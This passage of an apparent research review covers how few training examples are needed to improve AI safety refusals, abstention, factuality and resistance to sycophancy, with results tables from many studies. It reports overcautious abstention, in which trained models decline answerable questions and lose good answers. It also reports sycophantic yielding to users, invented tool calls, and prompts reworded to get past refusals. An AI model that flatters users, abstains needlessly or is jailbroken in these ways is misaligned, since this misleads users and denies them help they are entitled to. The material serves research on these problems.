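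| 10,000 | 93.21% | 7.02% |
| 20,000 | 95.85% | 8.86% |
| 30,000 | 96.73% | 8.46% |
| 50,000 | 96.40% | 7.21% |
| 53,101 | 96.89% | 6.26% |

The full-data safety score matches the one Wu and colleagues report for Qwen2-VL-7B. That model had already been through SFT on 20,000 examples from the same dataset, which raised its safety score from 71.49% to 87.14%. The first 1,000 preference examples added less than one point to that score. Using 20,000 cut the share of harmful answers from about 12% to 4%, and the remaining 33,000 cut it by about one more point.

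Over-refusal peaked at 20,000 examples, when the model had already made most of its safety gains. It then fell with larger datasets, but the cause is unclear. Larger datasets meant more training updates in this experiment too, and the model may have needed longer to learn which dangerous-looking images are harmless. The safety scores may also be circular, because the model that graded the answers was one of three that had voted on which training queries were safe.

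The choice of harmless prompts can also change the apparent trend. *SafeMol* (2026) describes safety training for a model that works with molecules. The attack success rate levelled off at around 2,000 examples. As the number of examples grew, the model refused fewer harmless requests about hazardous molecules but more harmless requests for experimental procedures. Averaging the two refusal rates would have hidden both trends.

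### Presenting the same pairs in a better order

A developer may be able to get more from a dataset by reordering its examples. Kumar and colleagues tested this with curriculum learning, which trains a model on easy examples before hard ones. They began with versions of three open models that had been deliberately altered to remove their refusal behaviour. They also built a cleaner dataset by checking 92,840 answer pairs from two public collections and keeping the 10,931 in which the chosen answer was safe and the rejected one was unsafe.

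To measure difficulty, they had the model answer each prompt before training, and a second program computed how similar in meaning that answer was to the chosen (safe) and rejected (unsafe) answers. A pair counted as easy if the model's answer was closer to the safe one, and hard if it was closer to the unsafe one.

The researchers sorted the pairs by difficulty and divided them into three equal groups, one for each stage of training. Each stage started with only the easiest pairs in its group and gradually added harder ones, with about half the group available a quarter of the way through the stage. At the end of each stage, the newly trained model replaced the frozen copy in the DPO loss, so the next stage measured changes relative to that model.

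The table gives the average share of harmful answers on three test collections.

| Training method and share of data | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, all data | 23.6% | 32.9% |
| Curriculum, 50% | 12.3% | 46.0% |
| Curriculum, 75% | 10.3% | 16.1% |
| Curriculum, all data | 11.4% | 4.0% |

The curriculum did better with 75% of the data, or roughly 6,500 pairs, than ordinary DPO did with all of it. Half the data was enough to do this for Llama but not for Qwen. For Qwen, adding the last quarter cut harmful answers under the curriculum from 16.1% to 4.0%. These are single runs, and such results can vary widely. When Kumar and colleagues repeated ordinary DPO on Qwen with three random seeds, the harmful rate on one of the test collections had a standard deviation of 10 points.

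In a separate comparison with three seeds per model, a fixed easy-to-hard order alone reduced harmful answers by about 4 points on average relative to ordinary DPO. Gradually widening the pool of pairs, without replacing the frozen copy, reduced them by 9.7 points. The complete method, which also replaces the frozen copy, reduced them by 13.6 points. Over-refusal stayed below 2% throughout, perhaps because these models almost never refused at the start.

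### When a few hundred examples are enough

The claim that a few hundred examples suffice applies best to models that rarely refuse at first and are tested with plain requests. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), base models hardly ever refused, while versions trained to follow instructions refused reliably. A base model therefore has much room to improve, and it may already have some of the knowledge it needs. Bianchi and colleagues found that even their LLaMA model trained without safety data usually rejected a prejudiced claim when asked for its opinion, but would write an argument for it when instructed to.

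A model trained on a few hundred refusal examples can refuse harmful requests more often than a commercial release. After Kim and Kim trained the base version of Mistral 7B on 256 refusals with reasons, along with ordinary instructions, it complied with 1% and 0% of the prompts in the two plain harmful sets. Mistral's released assistant complied with 69% and 78%. However, the released assistant also answered 89% of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, compared with 52% for Kim and Kim's model.

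If the starting model already refuses most plain requests, extra training has to address the harder cases that remain. This was true in the experiment by Guan and colleagues, which helps explain why 100 or 200 pairs achieved so little. More data can even make an already safe model slightly less safe. In the study by Wu and colleagues, the same SFT stage raised Qwen2-VL-7B's safety score by almost 16 points but lowered the newer Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 92.03% to 90.52%.

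The starting point also affects the final result. Kumar and colleagues repeated ordinary DPO on the normal release of Llama 3 8B, which still had its refusal behaviour. Its average harmful rate after training was about 2.5%, compared with about 22% for the version that had lost that behaviour. A developer who sees the lower figure might credit the preference pairs with safety that the model already had.

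Careful selection can greatly reduce the number of examples needed for training. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. Training on all 40,000 examples in the pool reduced attack success from 19–38% to 1–2.5%, and training on a carefully selected 700 did about as well. A simpler method, which asked a language model to judge the examples, needed 5,616, and one based on fixed rules needed 21,566. The researchers still needed the large pool to choose from.

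A larger training set can give worse results if its data is poor. Kumar and colleagues also built a set of 45,175 pairs from another public collection. It was about four times as large as their clean set but had only 4,617 distinct prompts. After ordinary DPO on the larger set, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 72% of the test prompts, compared with about 22% after training on the clean set. The larger set appeared to contain more labelling errors, and its many pairs per prompt may also have limited what the model could learn.

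A model that refuses most plain harmful prompts can comply much more often on harder tests. The Llama model that Kim and Kim trained on 256 refusals with reasons complied with only 2% of plain harmful prompts, but with an average of 21% across four harder prompt collections. Before safety training, the Qwen model used by Guan and colleagues helped with 6.1% of plain harmful prompts. With two wordings designed to get past refusal, it helped with 34.9% and 83.3% of the same prompts. A developer who tested only the plain prompts would have underestimated the problem and concluded that a little training had solved it.

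Scores on the two kinds of test sometimes move in opposite directions. SFT on 20,000 examples greatly improved Qwen2-VL-7B's average safety score, but its score on a collection of prompts worded to get past refusal fell from 72.5% to 54.3%. Wu and colleagues raised that second score to 85% only after adding preference training.

Even these tests mostly use fixed wordings, whereas a determined attacker can adjust a prompt until it works on a particular model. Kumar and colleagues tried this on Yi 1.5 9B. After ordinary DPO on thousands of clean pairs, the model gave harmful answers to about 10% of the prompts in the standard collections. The rate was 38% on 40 harmful requests that the researchers had reworded to get past that model's refusals, compared with 6% after curriculum training.

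## Hallucination: training a model to abstain and to state fewer falsehoods

A model doesn't need new knowledge to refuse a harmful request or to decline a question with missing information, so a developer may be able to teach it to abstain with very little training. Making a model's answers more accurate is harder. Training can make a model more likely to state the facts it has stored, but it can't recover facts that pretraining left out. For example, if a model never learned an obscure person's birthday, practice on other questions won't supply the date.

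*FLAME* (2024), an early project on training for factual accuracy, found that fine-tuning a model on facts it did not already have could make it hallucinate more. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on biographies generated with the help of retrieved documents. These biographies were more accurate than the ones the model wrote unaided, yet the model became less accurate after training on them. A plausible explanation is that it learned to write detailed claims whether or not it had the knowledge to support them.

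### One unanswerable question and ten updates

AbstentionOPSD, the method that Li and Gu used with the payphone question, relies on a model that can already abstain when told to. Each of its ten updates has four steps:

1. The model in training answers the question 32 times, with no instruction about abstaining.
2. A frozen copy of the original model reads the same question and the same answers, preceded by a two-sentence instruction. It says to answer if the given information is sufficient and otherwise to abstain.
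3. At each token of each answer, the program compares the probabilities that the two copies assign to every possible next token.
4. The program adjusts the weights of the model in training so that its probabilities move towards those of the frozen copy.

The loss at one token is

D = Σ p(v) × ln(p(v) / q(v))

where p(v) is the probability that the model in training gives to token v, q(v) is the probability under the instructed copy, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. D is zero when the copies agree, and large when the model in training favours a token that the instructed copy considers unlikely. The program averages D over the length of each answer so that long, circular answers don't dominate.

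Suppose an answer has just stated that the opening rate is missing and can continue only by assuming a rate or by abstaining. The model in training gives these options probabilities of 90% and 10%, while the instructed copy gives them 20% and 80%. D is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. In the middle of a multiplication, both copies would give the same digit a high probability, and D would be close to zero. Before training, the average D on the payphone question was only 0.043, so the copies had similar probabilities at most tokens, and a few tokens where they differed probably supplied most of the training signal.

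Li and Gu tested the models on 340 answerable and 404 unanswerable questions in mathematics, history and graduate-level science. The models had to answer the answerable questions correctly and abstain on the rest. The table gives the scores for Qwen3-4B.

| Method | Distinct training prompts | Unanswerable | Answerable | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 47.0% | 90.6% | 66.9% |
| Instruction in the prompt, no training | 0 | 74.8% | 90.3% | 81.9% |
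| Answerable and unanswerable problems | 1,120 | 76.7% | 90.0% | 82.8% |
| Unanswerable problems only | 672 | 83.4% | 89.1% | 86.0% |
| The payphone question alone | 1 | 86.1% | 87.1% | 86.6% |

The instruction alone produced about three quarters of the overall gain. The main practical advantage of training is that the model no longer needs the instruction.

Training on the single question also worked better than training on the set of 1,120 problems. Li and Gu attribute this to the answerable problems in the larger set, which taught the model little because the two copies already agreed on them. The run on 672 unanswerable problems supports this explanation, since its overall score was only 0.6 points, or about four questions, below that of the payphone run. So leaving out the answerable problems seems to have mattered more than using just one prompt.

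The overall scores also depend on the test's unusual mix, in which 54% of the questions are unanswerable. Compared with the untrained model, the payphone run gained 39.1 points on unanswerable questions and lost 3.5 on answerable ones. It would score higher overall than the untrained model if more than about 8% of a user's questions were unanswerable, and higher than the instruction alone if more than about 22% were. These thresholds assume that a made-up answer and a needless abstention are equally bad. They would be lower for a developer who considers made-up answers worse.

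The payphone run still involved roughly as much text as a set of 1,000 ordinary preference pairs. Qwen3-4B's answers to unanswerable test questions shrank from an average of about 4,500 tokens to 2,100, so its 320 training answers probably totaled between 0.7 and 1.4 million tokens. The limit of 8,192 tokens per answer puts the maximum at 2.6 million.

The larger Qwen3-8B gave similar results, with an overall score of 87.4% after training on the payphone question and 83.9% with the instruction alone. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B rose from 67.7% to 80.4% after four updates but fell to 73.1% by the tenth, below the 75.5% it achieved with the instruction alone. Li and Gu attribute the decline to growing caution. But the final model abstained on only 0.3% of answerable questions, and its accuracy on them was within a point of the untrained model's, so most of the decline must have come from unanswerable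 questions. A developer who stopped at ten updates would have scored higher with the instruction alone, and would have needed a separate set of test questions to find that out.

### Which example to use

Li and Gu also tried to predict which questions would work best. Before training, they ranked 599 unanswerable problems by D, on the theory that more disagreement between the copies gives the model more to learn. They then trained a separate model on each of six problems from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking.

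| Training problem | Rank out of 599 | Overall score | Needless abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top two | 1 and 2 | 83.9%, 82.5% | 3.5%, 2.9% |
| Middle two | 299 and 300 | 82.1%, 81.7% | 6.5%, 6.8% |
| Payphone question | 541 | 86.6% | 3.2% |
| Bottom two | 598 and 599 | 68.4%, 66.7% | 0%, 0% |

The scores for the six problems followed the predicted order exactly, but the payphone question, ranked 541st, scored higher than all of them. The ranking is useful mainly for avoiding bad choices. A developer who picked the top-ranked problems would have got 82.5% to 83.9%, only slightly above the 81.9% from the instruction alone. The headline result of 86.6% is the best of these seven runs, so it overstates what a typical good example achieves.

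The simpler defect in the bottom two problems is that both have answers. In one, a triangle has one angle twice the smallest and another three times the smallest, and the task is to find the largest. The angles must be 30, 60 and 90 degrees. In the other, the task is to find the smallest number of coins that meets several conditions, and the answer is 155. Whoever built the collection tried to make problems unanswerable by deleting a sentence, but these two could still be solved from what remained. The instructed copy had no good reason to abstain, so the model learned almost nothing from them.

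To test the same idea directly, Li and Gu restored the payphone question's missing sentence, which gave the opening rate as 25 cents a minute. Training on this version left the model's score on unanswerable questions at 45.8%, about where it started. Training on an answerable algebra problem raised the score to 50.0%, and training on one about picking apples raised it to 60.9%. Li and Gu count both as failures, but the second increase is too large to dismiss. In both cases, the frozen copy had the instruction about abstaining, which may have affected its word choices even though the problem had an answer.

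The subject of the question mattered less. Training on five short questions with no numbers, such as one asking what an unspecified policy requires in an unnamed case, gave an average overall score of 80.7%. As a side effect, the models wrote an average of about 5,000 tokens per unanswerable question, compared with 2,100 after the payphone run.

### What changed inside the model

Qwen3-4B could often identify missing information before any training. One test question asks for the total cost of a patient's six weeks of physical therapy at $125 an hour. In its reasoning, the untrained model identified that the number and length of the sessions were missing, but it then assumed one hour-long session a week and answered $750. After the payphone run, it identified the same gap and abstained.

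Li and Gu measured how often this happened by having a judge model read the reasoning for each of the 404 unanswerable questions, with the final answer hidden.

| Qwen3-4B | Reasoning identified the problem | Answered anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 316 of 404 | 135 of 316 (42.7%) |
| After 2 updates | 342 of 404 | 52 of 342 (15.2%) |
| After 10 updates | 356 of 404 | 16 of 356 (4.5%) |

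Training reduced the number of failures on unanswerable questions by about 158. In 119 of these, the model had identified the problem in its reasoning but answered anyway, so training mostly taught it to act on problems it could already identify.

A second measurement supports this. Li and Gu trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe averaged 0.957 across the layers of the untrained model and scored 0.955 on the trained model. The information was already in the untrained model, and training barely changed it. The probe used mathematics problems with missing premises, so the result may not hold for other kinds of unanswerable question.

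The researchers also asked why training on one question affected so many others. They compared the directions in which different training examples would first push the model's weights, using a similarity score where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The payphone question scored 0.81 against a batch of other unanswerable problems, while its answerable version scored 0.52. The payphone question scored −0.03 against training to refuse harmful requests, which suggests that training on it should have little effect on refusal. In practice, the model refused 60 of 64 harmful requests before training and 63 afterwards, and it refused none of 64 harmless ones.

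These scores are for the first step only. By the end of training, the total change in weights had a similarity of 0.16 to the change produced by the 1,120 problems, so the two runs produced similar behaviour through largely different weight changes.

### Teaching a model to prefer true statements

The payphone method works when the model, or at least its instructed copy, can detect that something is missing. Li and Gu acknowledge that it would not fix a subtle factual error that neither copy detects. To reduce false statements in ordinary answers, a developer needs training data that distinguishes true answers from false ones.

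Ordinary preference data often fails to do this, because people may choose a fluent, confident answer over a correct one. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, tried to correct the problem with two changes to DPO. They had GPT-4o-mini label each answer as factual or hallucinated, and swapped the chosen and rejected answers whenever the chosen one was hallucinated and the other was factual. They also changed the loss for pairs with a factual chosen answer and a hallucinated rejected one:

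L = −ln σ(β × (m − 100))

This is the ordinary DPO loss with 100 subtracted from the margin m, which keeps these pairs influential for longer. With β at 0.1 and a margin of 20, a pair's gradient weight is still above 0.999, compared with 0.119 under ordinary DPO.

The training set had 45,000 pairs, far more than in the abstention experiments. The chosen answer was factual and the rejected one hallucinated in 20,000 pairs, both were factual in 15,000, and both were hallucinated in 10,000. A language model produced some of the hallucinated answers by inserting two or three errors into correct ones. GPT-4o-mini then graded the trained models' answers from 0 to 10, and answers scoring below 5 counted as hallucinations.

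| Model | Before training | Ordinary DPO | Factuality-aware DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |

Ordinary DPO increased hallucination in five of the seven models. The factuality-aware version did better than ordinary DPO on all seven, and better than the starting model on all but Gemma 2 2B.

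The fivefold reduction for Qwen3 8B is less impressive than it looks because GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so the model may partly have learned that judge's preferences. The grades also mixed accuracy with other qualities. In one published example, the judge gave a refusal a factuality score of 9 but gave a 1 to an answer that went along with a request to break into encrypted communications, on the grounds that it promoted illegal acts. Some of the apparent gain in accuracy may therefore come from the model refusing more often.

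On AlpacaEval, a separate collection of 805 everyday requests, Qwen3 8B's hallucination rate was 1.7% before training and 3.0% after. That difference of about ten answers could be due to chance, but there is no sign of the large improvement seen on the original test.

Better evidence comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In the multiple-choice version, a model can't raise its score by abstaining or being vague. Qwen2.5 14B chose the true answer 50.0% of the time before training, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after factuality-aware DPO. This suggests the factuality-aware training made the model favour true statements over false ones, though Chaduvula and colleagues ran the test on only one model.

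They describe the trained model's answers as more cautious and concise, but they infer this from a lower overlap with reference answers and do not report whether the answers became shorter. Vague or incomplete answers counted as hallucinated under the labelling instructions, so the data should have discouraged vagueness. GPT-4o-mini's separate helpfulness ratings also suggest that the answers did not become vaguer. The ratings rose for all seven models on the main test and barely changed on AlpacaEval, where Qwen3 8B fell from 8.2 to 8.0 out of 10.

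Training on a quarter of the pairs, or about 11,000, reduced Qwen2.5 14B's hallucination rate only from 7.2% to 5.0%. Training on half of them reduced it to 1.2%, the same as a run with the full set. Training seems to become useful for this behaviour at around ten thousand pairs, far more than the single question that was enough for abstention.

### The cost in unanswered questions

A model that has learned to abstain on one kind of question may abstain too often on another. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tests this with questions about the video game Minecraft. The model receives passages from an old copy of the game's wiki. The test has 700 questions that can be answered from that copy and 300 about features added later, such as copper horse armour. On the later features, the model should say that it doesn't know. Claiming that copper horse armour does not exist counts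 as an error, because the old wiki can't establish that.

Thakur and colleagues took three models trained to abstain and compared them with the Qwen2.5 models they started from. Trust-Align learned from preference pairs to answer only from supplied documents. Liang and colleagues trained Abstain-R1 with reinforcement learning, and it uses its own prompt template. The abstention rates for the two Qwen models with the standard prompt are estimates based on their accuracy scores.

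| Model | Abstained, unanswerable | Abstained, answerable | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.7% | about 2% | 33 |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 56.4% | 33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.0% | about 4% | 53 |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 57.3% | 32 |
| Qwen2.5 3B with Abstain-R1's prompt | 75.7% | 24.1% | 52 |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 26.9% | 61 |

Trust-Align 3B's correct abstentions rose from 35.7% to 89.3%, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. Its abstention rate rose by about 54 percentage points on both answerable and unanswerable questions. The larger Trust-Align model became less able to tell the two types apart.

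The questions Trust-Align 3B declined confirm this. If its judgement had improved, it would have declined mainly questions it was likely to get wrong. Yet on the 395 answerable questions it declined, the original Qwen model scored 43.2%, not far below its 49.1% on all 700. Trust-Align 3B was also hardly more accurate on the questions it attempted, at 52.2% compared with 50.3%.

Abstain-R1 did better, but most of its gain came from its prompt. Giving the original Qwen model the same prompt raised its correct abstentions by 40 points, and training added another 12. Training also made the model abstain on about 3% more of the answerable questions. The trained model's accuracy on all answerable questions was 44.9%, compared with 49.1% for the original model with the standard prompt.

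This is a harsh test for both methods. Trust-Align trained its model to ignore its own knowledge when the documents lacked an answer, whereas the test allows models to use it. Abstain-R1 trained its model without any documents. The results measure how well the training carried over to a new setting, which developers often need to know.

On the test it was built for, Abstain-R1 improved much more. The original model abstained on 9.4% of unanswerable questions and 18.8% of answerable ones, so its abstentions were worse than random. After training, it abstained on 68.1% and 20.4%, respectively. The share of unanswerable questions on which it also correctly explained the problem rose from 0.6% to 55.1%. Training used about 4,600 worked answers for SFT, then reinforcement learning on problems from a collection of 50,000 pairs.

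Accuracy on answerable questions rose too, from 48.8% to 57.2%. But when Liang and colleagues repeated the training without any unanswerable questions, accuracy reached 67.5% and needless abstention almost disappeared. Accuracy was therefore about 10 points lower when the model also learned to abstain.

Yin and colleagues found a similar drawback in their tool-calling model. Reinforcement learning had taught the model to reason before using a tool, which doubled its score on ordinary tool tasks but also made it far more likely to invent a tool when none was available.

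| Model | Hallucinated with no tool | Hallucinated with an irrelevant tool | Score on ordinary tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| After reinforcement learning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| With an instruction not to invent tools | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| After DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

DPO removed about three fifths of the hallucination that reinforcement learning had added, but it also removed about half of the improvement on ordinary tasks. The trained model scored between its two predecessors on every measure.

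The instruction hardly helped, although it had a large effect on Qwen3-4B. The payphone method trains a model to imitate an instructed copy of itself, so the model can gain little if that copy still invents tools almost nine times out of ten. Testing an instruction first is therefore an easy way to predict whether that kind of training is worth trying.

### Better judgement or a different threshold

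Whether a model abstains depends on its judgement, which is how well it can tell answerable from unanswerable questions, and its threshold, which is how much doubt it needs before it declines. Training can change either, and the rewards used to train Abstain-R1 show how directly a developer can set the threshold.

Suppose a model estimates that a question has probability u of being unanswerable, and would answer correctly 70% of the time if it were answerable. A correct answer scores 1 point and a wrong one scores 0, so the expected score for answering is 0.7 × (1 − u). Abstaining with a correct explanation scores 1 point if the question is unanswerable and loses k points if it is answerable, so the expected score for abstaining is u − k × (1 − u). With no penalty, abstaining has the higher expected score when u is above 41%. With a penalty of 1 point, u has to be above 63%.

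Liang and colleagues trained the model with and without the penalty. Removing it raised abstention on unanswerable questions from 68.1% to 82.4%, and on answerable ones from 20.4% to 36.2%. The difference between the two rates barely changed, from 47.7 to 46.2 points, so the model became more cautious without becoming much better at telling the questions apart. A run with half the penalty abstained on only 63.9% of unanswerable questions, less often than either of the other runs, so variation between runs probably affects the results too.

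Changing the abstention threshold can still be very valuable. In the payphone experiment, the probe detected almost no change in the information inside Qwen3-4B, yet the difference between its two abstention rates rose from 47 to 83 points. The untrained model could already separate the questions well, but it almost never abstained unless abstaining was certain to be right, and it often answered even after finding the gap while reasoning. A small push toward abstaining was enough to make it use that information. Trust-Align pushed just as hard on models that had much less information to use in the Minecraft test, and mostly lost good answers.

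Improving judgement requires better information about the question. Abstain-R1 gained some through extensive training in identifying what was missing, but much of the benefit did not carry over to Minecraft. Supplying documents can help without training. Across 40 model configurations, Thakur and colleagues found that giving models five passages from the wiki raised average correct abstention from 17.1% to 56.4%. The share of answerable questions the models attempted also rose, from 90.6% to 97.3%.

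## Sycophancy: small training sets that lower it and ordinary ones that raise it

Training against sycophancy has the same problem as training to abstain. A model can become less willing to change its answer without getting better at telling when it should. Ordinary preference data can make a model more sycophantic, even when almost no examples show a model giving in to a user.

### Early work with synthetic prompts

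*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested Google's PaLM models, of up to 540 billion parameters, on questions with no correct answer, such as political ones. Larger models agreed with the user's view more often, and so did models trained to follow instructions. Models also agreed with false sums when the user did, although they rejected the same sums when the user gave no opinion.

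To reduce sycophancy, the team took public language tasks with known answers and added a user's opinion to each prompt. The correct answer did not depend on the opinion, so the models could learn to disregard it. Brief fine-tuning on these prompts made the models less sycophantic on new ones. The data took little work to produce because a program could generate it from existing labels.

Fine-tuning can raise sycophancy just as easily. *Not all biases are equal*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, found it surprisingly easy to make a model sycophantic, even with prompts that contained very little information about the user. The trained models were no longer truthful at all, although the strength of the effect depended on which user characteristic the prompt mentioned.

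### Resisting pressure and accepting evidence

In synthetic data of this kind, ignoring the user's opinion is always the right strategy because it never contains useful information, but in real conversations ignoring the user is often a mistake. Ma and colleagues therefore measured two rates. The yielding rate is the share of initially correct answers that a model abandons when the user suggests a wrong answer and asks whether it is sure. The updating rate is the share of initially wrong answers that the model corrects after reading a note that supports the right one.

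They trained four models with DPO on "anti-pressure" pairs, which rewarded keeping a correct answer. Each model had between 233 and 1,006 pairs, built from its own earlier behaviour. Each count is within three of the number of questions on which that model had resisted pressure before this training, so the pairs seem to have reinforced resistance the models already showed. Qwen3 8B had the most pairs because it yielded least.

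The table gives results for two of the models. The starting rates come from the questions used to build the training data, and the changes, in percentage points, come from separate test questions.

| Model and questions | Yielding before | Change | Updating before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, common misconceptions | 43.7% | −26.6 | 15.6% | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, obscure facts | 60.1% | −41.9 | 67.6% | +9.6 |
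| Llama 3.1 8B, fact-checking | 91.2% | −32.9 | 79.9% | −53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, algebra | 87.1% | −25.9 | 79.8% | −18.3 |
| Qwen3 8B, common misconceptions | 22.6% | +12.6 | 7.3% | +12.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, obscure facts | 6.1% | +17.4 | 59.2% | +2.3 |
| Qwen3 8B, fact-checking | 35.9% | +4.5 | 81.2% | −6.3 |
| Qwen3 8B, algebra | 3.9% | +9.9 | 67.3% | −1.7 |

After training, Llama yielded less on all four sets of questions. On the fact-checking questions, however, it still gave up about 58% of its correct answers when pressured without a reason, and it corrected only about 26% of its wrong answers when shown evidence, down from about 80%. At most about 55 of its 336 training pairs could have come from these questions, because the untrained model rarely resisted pressure on them.

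The source of the evidence also mattered. On the algebra questions, Llama's updating rate fell by 18 points when the note appeared as a neutral reference, but by 53 points when the user presented the same text as a personal view. The model seems to have learned to give less weight to whatever the user asserts, including sound arguments.

Qwen3 had the largest training set and became more likely to yield on all four sets of questions. On obscure facts, its yielding rate rose from about 6% to about 23%. When Ma and colleagues used only the chosen answers, for SFT, yielding fell slightly on three of the four sets and rose only on algebra. The contrast between chosen and rejected answers therefore seems to have caused much of the increase, though the experiment does not show how. If a model already resists pressure well, adding more pairs of this kind may do more harm than good.

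### Training on both behaviours

To correct the side effects of the anti-pressure pairs, Ma and colleagues added 786 to 986 pairs per model that rewarded changing a wrong answer when the evidence supported the change. For Llama 3.1, yielding on the fact-checking questions still fell by 26 points, and the worst side effect disappeared, with updating rising slightly instead of collapsing. On algebra, however, training on both kinds of pair raised yielding by 11 points, whereas the anti-pressure pairs alone had lowered it by 26.

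Across the four models and four sets of questions, joint training improved yielding and both measures of updating in 9 of 16 cases. In one of the other seven, a single measure worsened by only half a point, so counting all seven as failures slightly overstates the problem. Qwen3 gained least, as its yielding rate rose on three sets and barely changed on the fourth.

One possible reason is that the two behaviours share many neurons. On the questions about misconceptions, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons most involved in yielding, depending on the model, were also among the 50 most involved in updating. Training only the neurons behind yielding would therefore also change many of those behind updating.

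The evidence in these tests always supports the correct answer, so a model that accepted every reference note would get full marks for updating. Even a perfect score on both measures wouldn't show whether a model would accept a false or irrelevant note, which a person trying to mislead it could easily supply.

Another approach trains the reasoning that comes before the answer. Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, argue that earlier fine-tuning methods often overcorrect, so that models reject users who are right and defend their own mistakes. Their method explores many lines of reasoning for each question and rewards each step by how much it reduces the model's uncertainty about the answer. For example, a model split evenly between its own answer and the user's has an uncertainty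 of 1 bit. If recalling a relevant fact moves the split to 90–10, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits and the reward for that step is 0.53.

A reasoning step can reduce the model's uncertainty by making it confident in a wrong answer, so the method also needs a reward for a correct final answer. Beigi and colleagues report that the method improved truthfulness by 31.9% to 46.4% across three models of about 7 billion parameters. It requires far more generated text than training on a few hundred preference pairs, because the search produces several complete lines of reasoning for each question.

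### A thousand pairs and a sham control

Pandey used a simpler setting, in which a user asks whether a belief about a quiz answer is correct. Training on 1,000 pairs reduced sycophantic answers from 28% to 2% in Mistral 7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma 2 2B. If these rates come from the 50 wrong beliefs in the held-out set, sycophantic answers fell from 14 to 1 in Mistral and from 26 to 14 in Gemma. Both drops are unlikely to be due to chance.

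Each model also had a sham version, trained on the same prompts but with the chosen and rejected answers randomly swapped. The sham runs used the same number of updates and trained the same number of weights, but their labels did not consistently favor correcting the user. They therefore show the effects of DPO that don't depend on what the pairs teach.

Pandey used this control to check whether the training had damaged the model's internal signal that the user is wrong. Pandey trained a probe on the model's activations to tell wrong user beliefs from correct ones, then tested whether it could separate true from false statements that no user had endorsed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the probe scored 0.844 on the untrained Mistral model, 0.843 after sham training and 0.836 after anti-sycophancy training. For Gemma, the scores were 0.674, 0.676 and 0.648.

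Both changes after anti-sycophancy training were larger than the sham changes but within Pandey's preset margin of 0.05. The signal therefore remained, and Mistral in particular seems to have learned to use information it already had, much like the model trained on the payphone question. The result for Gemma is less informative because its probe was weak from the start.

The sham runs rule out the possibility that DPO in general changed the signal and masked an effect of the preferences. They provide less evidence about the fall in sycophancy, which Pandey measured against the untrained models. The test is also narrow, because the held-out questions use the same wording as the training prompts and involve only one message from the user. A model could pass and still give in when the user objects a second time.

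### Approval of the user's conduct

Many people ask language models for advice about their relationships, where there is often no correct answer to defend. Social sycophancy is excessive approval of the user's conduct. One way to measure it is the endorsement rate, the share of approving answers among those that clearly approve of or criticise what the user did.

People who ask for advice have often behaved reasonably, so the target for a model's approval rate should be above zero. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets a different target for each kind of question. For general advice, the model should approve as often as people do when they answer the same questions. For stated plans to cause harm, it should never approve. For posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong,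 it should match the top-rated reply.

Their method builds its own preference pairs in four steps:

1. A frozen copy of the model lists people whom the advice could affect and selects three. For a user who wants AI to write reviews of research papers, it chose the papers' authors, the organiser overseeing the reviews and the user's partner.
2. The model writes ten answers, some of them from the viewpoints of these people.
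3. The frozen copy judges whether each of the three, and the user, would accept or veto each answer.
4. An answer that everyone accepts becomes the chosen one, and an answer that anyone vetoes becomes the rejected one.

The training loss is DPO plus a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen answer. The team applied the method to four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

| Test | Before training | After training | Target |
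|---|---|---|---|
| General advice: gap from the human endorsement rate | 17.8 points | 8.0 points | 0 |
| Plans to cause harm: endorsed | 34.4% | 3.4% | 0% |
| Users whom the forum judged wrong: cleared by the model | 75.0% | 34.1% | 0% |
| Same conflict told by each side: both cleared | 62.9% | 26.6% | 0% |

A model can't do well on the last test just by being harsh, because blaming both sides also counts as an error. The trained Qwen3 8B made the two errors about equally often on this test, but on the ordinary forum posts it more often blamed users whom the forum had cleared.

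The result for general advice should be treated with more caution. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tuned the method on separate advice questions until the model's endorsement rate matched the human rate, so some of the improvement comes from tuning directly for that match. A model could also match the human rate while approving of the wrong users. After training, Qwen3 8B took a clear position in only 282 of 1,000 answers to the advice questions, so its endorsement rate has a margin of error of up to 6 percentage points.

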